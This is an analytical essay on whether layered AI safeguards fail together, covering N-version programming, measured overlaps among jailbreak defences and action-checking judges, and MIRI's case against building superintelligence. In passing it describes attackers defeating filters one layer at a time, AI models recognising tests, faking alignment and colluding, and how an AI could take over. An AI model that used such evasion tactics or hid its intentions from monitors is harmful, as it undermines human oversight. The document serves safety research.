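For the same reason, a weaker layer can be the better addition. Suppose the existing layer misses 10% of cases, and a developer can add one of two others. The first option misses only 5% of all cases, but it misses 40% of those that get past the existing layer, so 4% of cases get through both. The second option misses 20% of cases, independently of the existing layer, so 2% get through both. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail differently from existing ones, even if they fail more often.

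Layers can fail on the same requests without influencing each other, because some requests are harder for every layer to recognise. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, and each layer misses 70% of the hard requests and one in thirty of the rest, which again makes 10% overall. If the layers judge each request separately, two together miss 5% of harmful requests, and three miss about 3.4%. Ten layers let through about one harmful request in 350, compared with one in ten billion if their failures were independent across all harmful requests.

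Failures can also overlap because the layers depend on the same people. Downer describes an airliner on which several engines failed during one flight, after the same maintenance staff had serviced all three and left out the same seals each time. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off both its cyber classifiers and the automatic review of risky actions for its tests. Two layers that one team can turn off for the same test are not independent, even if they work differently.

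### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Its supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

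Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another version that they had good reason to trust.

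Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two tests. If failures were independent, about 126 tests with joint failures would be expected from the programs' individual failure rates. The actual number was about ten times that, far too large a difference for chance to explain.

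Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them too. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59, because the Californian program also failed on many other tests. Yet a system that failed only when both programs failed would have done no better than the Virginian program alone.

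Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not for a computer that rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation also applies to AI, developers who test and repair each safeguard separately may end up with safeguards whose remaining faults are mostly shared.

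The experiment has clear limits. The programs were short, they all solved the same problem, and students with little professional experience wrote most of them. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

The two researchers did not conclude that the method was useless. In their data, no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed at once, so a majority vote of all 27 would always have been right. Downer reports that in other experiments, too, components with different designs were safer together than identical copies, but less safe than if they had failed independently.

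According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made code so cheap to write. This removes the main objection, which was cost, but versions written by the same model may contain the same mistakes. AI safeguards could have the same problem if a developer builds several of them from one model, though how strongly real safeguards overlap needs to be measured.

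Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Showing with 95% confidence that two layers fail together less than once in 100 million cases would take about 300 million tests with no joint failure. AI filters, however, miss enough attacks that a few thousand attempts are enough for a developer to measure how often two filters miss the same attack. Multiplying the layers' failure rates becomes dangerous when somebody uses it to claim that many layers together almost never fail, because nobody can check that claim.

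### Attackers and accidents

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash and lost all four engines. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The pilots restarted the engines once the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The engines were backups for one another, but by bad luck the aircraft had met a hazard that could stop them all at once.

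Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that people who protect nuclear sites face intelligent opponents, who may think of a method that never occurred to the designers. The joint miss rate describes how often a randomly drawn case gets through, but an attacker chooses the cases and cares only whether one gets through and how long it takes to find.

If two layers each miss 10% of attempts independently, and the attacker tries at random, success takes 100 attempts on average. If their misses have a correlation of 0.43, it takes about 21. But an attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt may be able to defeat the layers one at a time, so that the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. That takes about ten attempts per layer, or 20 for two layers and 100 for ten. Random attempts against ten independent layers would take ten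 billion on average.

This is the worst case for the defender. It requires that the attacker's method for defeating one layer still works while they tackle the next, and that the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt. A developer can withhold that information. Extra attempts also give a monitor more chances to detect the attacker, so even layers that only add to the attacker's work can be useful.

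Layers with different designs can still fail together, because their designers may share an idea of what is normal. Downer gives the example of aircraft engines built to withstand birds of up to four pounds. A 20-pound swan will strain all of them. An attacker will deliberately look for cases that fall outside the designers' shared assumptions.

Nuclear regulators therefore specify the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number and abilities. Bunn notes that a guard force that does well against three attackers may be hopeless against ten, so its "effectiveness" means little unless the attackers are specified. Mock attackers then try to break in, using weapons like those in laser tag but more realistic. The guards know it is a test, so this method partly resembles testing a model that recognises evaluations. Anyone reporting a joint miss rate for AI safeguards likewise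 needs to state who was attacking and for how long.

### What an extra layer costs

Extra layers require money and computing, add delay, and can block honest users' requests. If ten filters each wrongly block 1% of innocent requests, users lose 1% of those requests when the filters all block the same ones, but almost 10% when the filters make their errors independently. Filters that work in different ways may catch more attacks between them, but they are also likely to block more innocent requests.

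Adding a layer can even make a system more dangerous. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, but Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his three reasons.

His first reason is that an added part can cause a failure that disables everything else. Downer illustrates this with hypothetical, very unreliable aircraft engines. Each has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, which can otherwise fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four it rises to 3.9%, because the extra risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit of the spare engines. Boeing used similar reasoning, with far better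 engines, when it gave the 777 two. AI may offer an example of a safeguard creating a new danger. OpenAI suspected that training against prompt injections led an agent to write scripts for copying email.

The second reason is shirking: people take less care when they believe somebody else is checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down. The people who maintain AI filters and answer the alarms might also take less care when there are other layers, even though the filters themselves work no differently.

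Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because a backup exists. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers had worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working, but managers took comfort from the second seal behind it, which the cold also affected. This explanation is disputed, and other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules and culture. An AI company could make a similar mistake by trusting the number of its safeguards and releasing a more dangerous model.

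Norman adds that conscientious workers will defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door. OpenAI ran its cyber tests without classifiers, which would have blocked the exercises, and this fits Norman's description fairly well. So a layer that gets in the way of work is likely to be missing at some of the most dangerous moments.

These are good reasons to choose layers carefully, but they don't show that extra layers usually do harm. Bunn found that Sagan's account of shirking depended heavily on the assumption that a single guard was 75% effective and each new guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Protection then peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, protection reaches about 92% with five guards and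 declines slowly after that. Bunn thought the second version more plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards, but neither man had data on the real effect.

Ghaffarzadegan later simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Only the first, modelled as guards who secretly worked for the attackers, made security worse as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated that problem, while overcompensation did no damage by itself but left the system easier to disrupt. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions.

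Bunn wanted researchers to settle the matter with results from the mock attacks. AI developers can do the equivalent at much lower cost by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately and counting how many attacks get past every safeguard.

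## Evidence on whether AI safeguards fail together

Researchers have only recently begun to count how often AI safeguards miss the same attacks. Dung and Mai (2025) tried to predict such overlaps by reasoning about how each technique works. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that security specialists routinely recommend stacking safeguards around a language model, but that nobody had measured the overlap for any pair of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it for seven.

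### Predicting the overlap

Dung and Mai compare seven ways of training or designing a model to behave safely. Three are cheap and fit into how companies already train models. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers. In AI feedback, another model rates them against written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which can end up better at the task than the supervisor.

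The other four are less established. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and the developer rewards the one that convinces a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others, would explain and predict but pursue no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and the developer trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

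For each technique, the two authors ask whether it might fail under seven conditions:

- the safety tax is more than companies will pay
- capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims
- AI systems collude with each other
- something triggers emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training spoils a model's behaviour generally
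- judging an answer is no easier than producing it
- good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations

In the table, "yes" means that the condition threatens the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
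| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Five conditions threaten all three cheap techniques, so a company that uses all three remains vulnerable to all five. This is because each technique adjusts a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and each depends on somebody judging the model's answers correctly. As some experimental support for this, Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training could all fail to remove a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular trigger.

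Debate and representation engineering are the most promising pair. Debate should expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, and four conditions threaten debate but not representation engineering. Only the safety tax, in the last column, threatens both, and it differs from the other conditions because one technique can't make up for another's cost. If debate is too expensive, companies will leave it out, and only representation engineering will be left to catch a model that is pretending. The authors knew of no leading model trained with debate, and they say it is an open question whether debate works in practice.

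The table and the text disagree in places. In the table, neither pretence nor collusion threatens iterated amplification, but the text says both might. The text also counts very high capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". The disagreement about representation engineering matters most for the recommended pair. The discussion says at one point that only pretence threatens representation engineering, but the table and the detailed analysis also list failure to carry over to new situations. If the table is right, the pair shares this weakness, which threatens six of the seven techniques.

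Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and they leave out filters, monitoring and testing. A shared "yes" means that each of the two techniques has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, but they might still rarely fail at the same time. The table can therefore help identify which pairs are worth measuring, but it can't replace those measurements.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

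Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that is easy to attack. Two were filters that examined the wording of a request, two were probes that read the model's internal activity, and one was a separate guard classifier. The sixth was an instruction that primed the model to refuse. The seventh sent the model several slightly altered copies of each request and used the majority's response. The researchers ran an automated attack against each safeguard three independent times, trying to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

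The researchers separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attacker who works on each safeguard separately can get the same harmful requests past all of them. The second is whether a single attack can get past two safeguards. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack. The answers to the first two don't determine the answer to the third. For example, two filters might both let through help with the same crime, but only in response to attacks that the other filter would have caught.

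When the researchers ran the attack against each safeguard separately, it tended to succeed on the same requests. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because the researchers also ran the attack several times against the model with no safeguard, and the results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. Five of the 21 pairs were above it, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the 0.62 differed from one another by up to 0.094.

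Much of the correlation arose because the unprotected model complied with some requests far more readily than others. Controlling for these differences removed 71% of the average correlation among the fifteen pairs of safeguards. The safeguards were far from independent, but the experiment could not show that any two shared a weakness beyond this common source. The overlap helps an attacker whatever its cause, but the cause matters to the developer, who might do more good by making the model itself more resistant to such requests than by adding another filter.

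The researchers then sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. Four of the seven let the model's own answer through at least 770 times. One filter and one probe blocked nothing, so their failures were perfectly correlated, but this showed only that neither had any effect on these prompts. The same filter blocked all 100 prompts from another known attack. It was therefore brittle in the full sense, and testing it only on that second attack would have made it look perfect.

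The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second automated attack, which used a different method and about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model and 19% of the time with the classifier in place. The two rates come from separate searches, so the comparison is rough, but the classifier seems to have given very little protection against this attack. A developer who had tested with only the original attack would have missed this weakness and kept the classifier as the strongest layer.

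The original attack succeeded 2% of the time against the full stack and 3% against the classifier alone, a difference too small to show any benefit from the other six layers. Without the classifier, those six together let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of them alone, so stacking did help. But only 47% of requests had got past all six when each was tested separately, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Four stacks of two safeguards each did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

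The stack also refused most harmless requests. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of a set of 100 harmless requests. With the full stack, it refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused when used alone. Some of the safeguards change how the model answers, and combining them caused these extra refusals. On another set of harmless requests, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the stack refused 398 of 400.

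The experiment with Llama 2's chat version, which refuses more readily, shows a more extreme version of the same trade-off. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless requests. Without the classifier, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, again more than the rate predicted from the separate results, which was 1.3%. Because the attack rarely succeeded here, the correlation between runs with no safeguard varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too much to serve as a baseline.

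Researchers can measure shared failures this way only if the safeguards fail fairly often, so they learn most about weak safeguards that no developer would rely on. Alotaibi and Ahmed call measuring shared failures among effective safeguards an open problem. They also cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. This is the best case for an attacker, because the total effort is the sum of the effort needed to break each layer, rather than the product.

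Anthropic's results support mixing methods more strongly. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of detectors on conversations from their attack tests. A probe inside the model and a separate classifier gave less correlated scores than two separate classifiers did, although all the detectors were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probes around Vicuna had blocked almost nothing under attack, so how well a layer is built matters a good deal, as well as its type.

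### Rules and model judges for agents

An agent can delete a database in a single step, so some developers check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how two kinds of check overlap on 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. The first kind was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The second kind was language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

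The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. Adding the second judge therefore removed about half of the first one's misses, while adding the rules to a judge removed almost nine-tenths.

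To compare such stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*

Here *J* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p₁p₂*). The formula gives *n*, the number of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would together have the same joint miss rate. If two layers fail on exactly the same cases, *n* is 1. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge are equivalent to about 2.

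This reading works only when the layers have similar miss rates. If one is much weaker, *n* can be close to 2 even though the weaker layer adds nothing. For example, a crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions would have produced an *n* above 1.8 with any judge, even under complete overlap. Yang therefore reports the minimum *n*, its value under complete overlap, beside each result. This minimum was close to 1 for most of the main pairs.

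The pattern held when Yang counted referrals to a person as misses. On this stricter count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, a judge paired with the rules was worth 1.9 to 2.1, and all four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies did not help much. OpenAI's model paired with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek was worth 1.26 layers when tested on part of the collection.

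A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. A set of extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule list's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions did catch a few that the judges had missed. A developer who compares products by their separate accuracy could easily pay for one that catches nothing the existing checks miss.

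These results favour combining rules with judges, but they don't show that rules are a strong layer. The rule list missed 53% of a group of 87 dangerous actions, mostly in cloud computing and other areas the main rules were not written for, compared with about 6% elsewhere. These misses occurred without an attacker trying to evade the rules. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, so the rules may be the most brittle layer in this stack as well as the most independent.

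Yang also tried to show that the rules and the judges were independent, using a limit set before the main re-run of the judges. The test failed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate connection. On another research team's examples, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. So the close match between 1.3% and 1.4% shouldn't be taken as a general result.

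The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. A referral only helps if someone is there to deal with it. For 50 of the 112 batches sent to one Anthropic model, the service used an older version than Yang had requested, usually with no sign except an entry in the technical record. A company that rents a judge from another company may therefore not always know which model is checking its agents.

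### Errors that language models share

Model judges may fail on the same cases because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

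*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. If the trend continues, using one company's best model to check another's will become less useful as both improve. Kim and colleagues show that a model marking other models' answers gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

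The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Filters make yes-or-no decisions, so two filters that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) addresses more directly whether layers fail together. It found that nine model judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on less than one item in the whole set. By a standard statistical measure, different from the one used for agents' actions, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

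Shared errors do more harm to a majority vote than to a system where any one model can block an answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If any one of the 15 could block a wrong answer, as a layer in a defence usually can, wrong answers would get through on only the remaining 1.6% of questions.

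Code written by AI seems to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) says that two research teams have repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students, and that both found many shared failures.

*SAGE* (2026) warns that layers will fail together if they share training data, base models, infrastructure or the same list of forbidden content. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that models from different companies may also share design choices and evaluation methods. Buying each layer from a different supplier removes some of this overlap, but much of the suppliers' training data still comes from the same public text.

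### How far the measurements apply

The experiments all show that developers shouldn't calculate a stack's protection from separate miss rates. Their results differ on whether layers that work differently fail differently. The rules and judges clearly did, Anthropic's probe and classifiers did to a lesser extent, and the safeguards around Vicuna did not. The Vicuna result may be because most of those safeguards hardly affected the attack, so differences in how they worked made little difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend measuring the assembled stack, as does Yang, who suggests first choosing layers that work differently.

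Vicuna and Llama 2 each have seven billion parameters, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that their results hold for leading models or for the safeguard stacks that companies keep secret. A leading company can train its classifiers on far more attacks and adjust its layers to work together. That should reduce false refusals in particular, since Anthropic's filters refuse very few ordinary requests. But the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes suggests that model-based layers could overlap more in leading systems. We therefore can't infer from the small-model results whether layered safeguards would work better or worse on leading models.

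The written cases in Yang's study have a different weakness. The main collections came from the project that built the rule list, and the developers had added rules after some of the cases exposed gaps. The cases are also fixed, whereas an attacker would search for actions that get past both layers and repeat them. The joint miss rate of 1.3% helps estimate how often both layers would miss an accident by a well-meaning agent, if the cases resemble its work. For deliberate attacks, it mainly shows that some actions can get past both layers.

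Safeguards may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, which complicates both experiments. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 34% of the average correlation on Llama 2 and 71% on Vicuna. For the model judges, Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how difficulty was measured and misses were counted. The rest could come from shared training data or from difficulty that the researchers did not capture. The cause affects which safeguard to add next. A judge with a different design may help if the layers share a design flaw, but probably not if the case is hard for anything that reads the same text. In that case, a check on something else, such as who is asking or what the agent has permission to do, would be a better choice.

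### Causes that technical and legal layers might share

Nobody has measured whether technical safeguards and laws fail together, and most of the laws are too new to provide many cases. Ghanem's distinction between independent organisations and independent failures is still a useful starting point for reasoning about what could weaken both at once. Under an established software standard, a reviewer has to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet this requirement and still have the same blind spots if they use the same AI model.

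A regulator can also share a company's blind spots simply by relying on the company's own reports. If it only reads the report of a developer's test, it will miss every dangerous model that the test missed, however carefully it reads. A different test might catch some of them. The AI Office has depended on material that companies supplied, and so did METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

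Evaluation awareness could make safeguards more likely to fail together. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the company's framework will not require stronger safeguards, its safety case will look sound, and the regulator will receive a report showing no problems. These layers will all fail because they rely on the same misleading result, even though they look separate. An outside tester helps only if the model doesn't recognise that test too.

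Competition is another plausible common cause. When companies race, each has more reason to cut back on monitoring, loosen its framework and ask legislators for a delay. Governments face some of the same pressure, because they don't want their companies to fall behind or to lose access to foreign technology. But not every delay has this cause, since the technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules could have been late without any race.

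Companies and legislators may also share assumptions about which harms matter. The companies' frameworks and the EU's rules for the most advanced models both focus mostly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a harm outside these categories could get past both. Legislators can correct this, as the EU did when it banned systems that make non-consensual intimate images.

Safeguards may fail together less often than this suggests, because when one layer fails visibly, people often strengthen the others, as happened after the Hugging Face breach. Two layers that would have failed together before an incident may therefore not do so afterwards. This only reduces later harm, so it offers little protection if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

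These common causes are least likely to affect layers that don't rely on the developer's own account, such as a victim's security systems, DNA screening and reports from employees. Those layers can still be weak, as the rule list for agents was weak in fields it wasn't written for.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure such connections. It divides the rate at which a checker misses the developer's own faults by the rate at which it misses faults that somebody else has planted. A ratio of 1 means that the checker's misses are independent of the developer's mistakes, and a higher ratio means that they share blind spots. An AI regulator could adapt this by having a third party plant faults in a test system, then comparing what the company and the regulator's own staff find. The closest exercise so far is METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI, which found weaknesses in the company's monitoring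 that OpenAI's staff had missed. But nobody planted any faults in the pilot, so any weaknesses that both sides missed remain unknown.

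## What people conclude from brittleness

Nobody has measured how often safeguards fail together against a model more capable than the people testing it. The most drastic conclusion drawn from brittleness is that nobody should build such a model yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue for this conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are writing about superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Problem* describes as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. They do not claim that today's chatbots could kill everyone.

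### The argument for not building superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares do not present their case as a numbered list, but their texts support this reconstruction:

1. Present safeguards will fail under conditions that superintelligent AI will create.
2. Such a failure could be irreversible.
3. Combining safeguards does not lower the risk enough.
4. Better safeguards will not arrive in time.
5. Therefore nobody should build superintelligent AI now.

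### Premise 1: safeguards will fail in new conditions

MIRI's researchers expect a trained model to pursue proxies, meaning goals that correlated with the intended one during training. They call these proxies "brittle in the face of increasing intelligence" and compare them to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the point at which an AI could take over if it tried. They call the periods on either side of it Before and After. Before, developers can see an AI misbehave and correct it, but After, "the artificial superintelligence must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", as a reader quotes them in the comments on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. In an online supplement to the book, they illustrate the problem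 by imagining that a colleague called Bob is made mock dictator of a town to find out how he would rule a country. The townspeople can still overpower Bob, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of how he would rule a country. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind instead, but to apply what they learned to a more capable successor, they would need a theory of how minds change, which they couldn't fully test in advance.

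Barak objects that there will be many generations of models, each with somewhat more responsibility than the last. He expects any tendency to pursue hidden aims to cause growing failures long before a model could take over. Otherwise, a model that makes mistakes at everything else would have to hide its intentions perfectly and wait for a later generation to act on them. His critics reply that developers will fix the misbehaviour they see, but can't find out whether their monitoring catches the rest until an AI actually has the chance to take over. If the monitoring fails then, the critics argue, developers can't improve it and try again.

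The two sides disagree about how many faults developers would catch, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there are 20 steps between present models and superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of reaching superintelligence without a serious fault remaining is 12% if developers miss every fault, 82% if they notice and repair nine in ten, and 98% if they notice and repair 99 in 100. Barak's position is convincing for faults that a model cannot hide. It is less convincing for the last few steps, because models already behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model that could take over would have more to gain from hiding its faults.

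The comparison with evolution may also be too pessimistic. Animals had no concept of genetic fitness while natural selection was shaping them, whereas a language model learns a great deal from its training text about what people want. Training can build on that information when shaping the model's goals, although having the information doesn't guarantee that the model will share people's goals.

### Premise 2: a failure could be irreversible

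MIRI's researchers ask readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could run fewer by planning better. They could also simultaneously prepare many ways to seize power, and only one would have to work.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such scenarios wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity of power. In his view, any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, quotes this view in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point exceed human intelligence. This is a good answer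 to anyone who doubts that AI will keep improving, but it doesn't establish that greater intelligence would be enough to overpower everybody.

Lawfare's review calls the book's thesis unproven for a similar reason. It lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These are serious objections to the estimate by MIRI's research leaders that the chance of extinction is above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

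But premise 2 is only that a failure *could* be irreversible, and some optimists accept that. Barak argues that a takeover would require several abilities, such as cyberattack and biological weapons design, which will probably develop at different times. But he also thinks that once every part of the economy relies on AI, models that all turned malicious at once could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction.

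### Premise 3: combining safeguards is not enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this premise least directly. MIRI's statement doesn't discuss layered defence as such, but it rejects several possible extra layers. Developers could make a superintelligence safe by burying it deep underground with no network and no human contact, but then it would be useless. They could try to deceive it, but a mind good at noticing contradictions would probably discover the deception. A superintelligence could also try many routes at once, including ones no designer had considered.

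The underlying worry is that one cause could defeat every layer. Let *c* be the chance that a superintelligence can get past all of them for a shared reason, for example because it understands them better than their designers do. Let *j* be the chance that they all fail in other circumstances. The total risk is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*j*

If *c* is 5%, improving the layers to cut *j* from 1% to 0.01% reduces the total only from about 6% to about 5%. The experiments with written rules and model judges help estimate *j* for ordinary mistakes, but nobody has a good estimate of *c*.

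The best reply is that some layers, such as DNA screening, don't depend on outwitting the AI. They might lower *c*, or delay an attack long enough for someone to notice it. MIRI would answer that an intelligent enough adversary will look for a route that avoids them. Both points are reasonable. The premise is plausible for a system far more capable than its overseers and with wide access to the world, but much weaker for one that is only slightly more capable or has little access.

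### Premise 4: better safeguards will not arrive in time

In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that with "the techniques we actually have", developers are not on course to build a powerful AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone. He explains that he is not asking for perfect alignment or mathematical proof. MIRI's researchers think the necessary work could take several generations. As an example of what is missing, they point out that training on human ratings breaks down when people can no longer understand what they are rating. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2023 and set up a team to solve it, but disbanded the team ten months later.

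AI might shorten the work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that a trustworthy model with roughly human capabilities could build a slightly more capable successor that is also trustworthy, and so on. At first, each model would face much the same problem as its human developers. On LessWrong, a reader of *The Problem* guessed that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

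MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence. That approach must start with a trustworthy model, and trust has to remain justified at every later step. But nobody knows that alignment will take generations, and help from AI is a good reason to doubt it. Companies and governments also have some control over how much time is available. Someone could therefore accept the rest of the argument and conclude that developers should slow down until safeguards catch up.

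### What brittleness leaves open

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if stopping would be better than going on. Let *p* be the chance of an irreversible disaster if development continues, *q* the chance under a policy of stopping, *D* the harm a disaster would do, and *B* the benefits people would lose by stopping. Stopping is better if

(*p* − *q*)*D* > *B*

The evidence that safeguards are brittle only helps to estimate *p*, not the benefits or drawbacks of a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 10%. If one careful company stops and its competitors continue, the risk might fall to 9.5%. If everyone stops, it might fall to 1%, a reduction 18 times as large. Anyone who recommends a policy needs to estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

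Yudkowsky and Soares add the premise that an effective worldwide ban is possible and worth its downsides. MIRI thinks that action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. It wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing on how to shut that work down.

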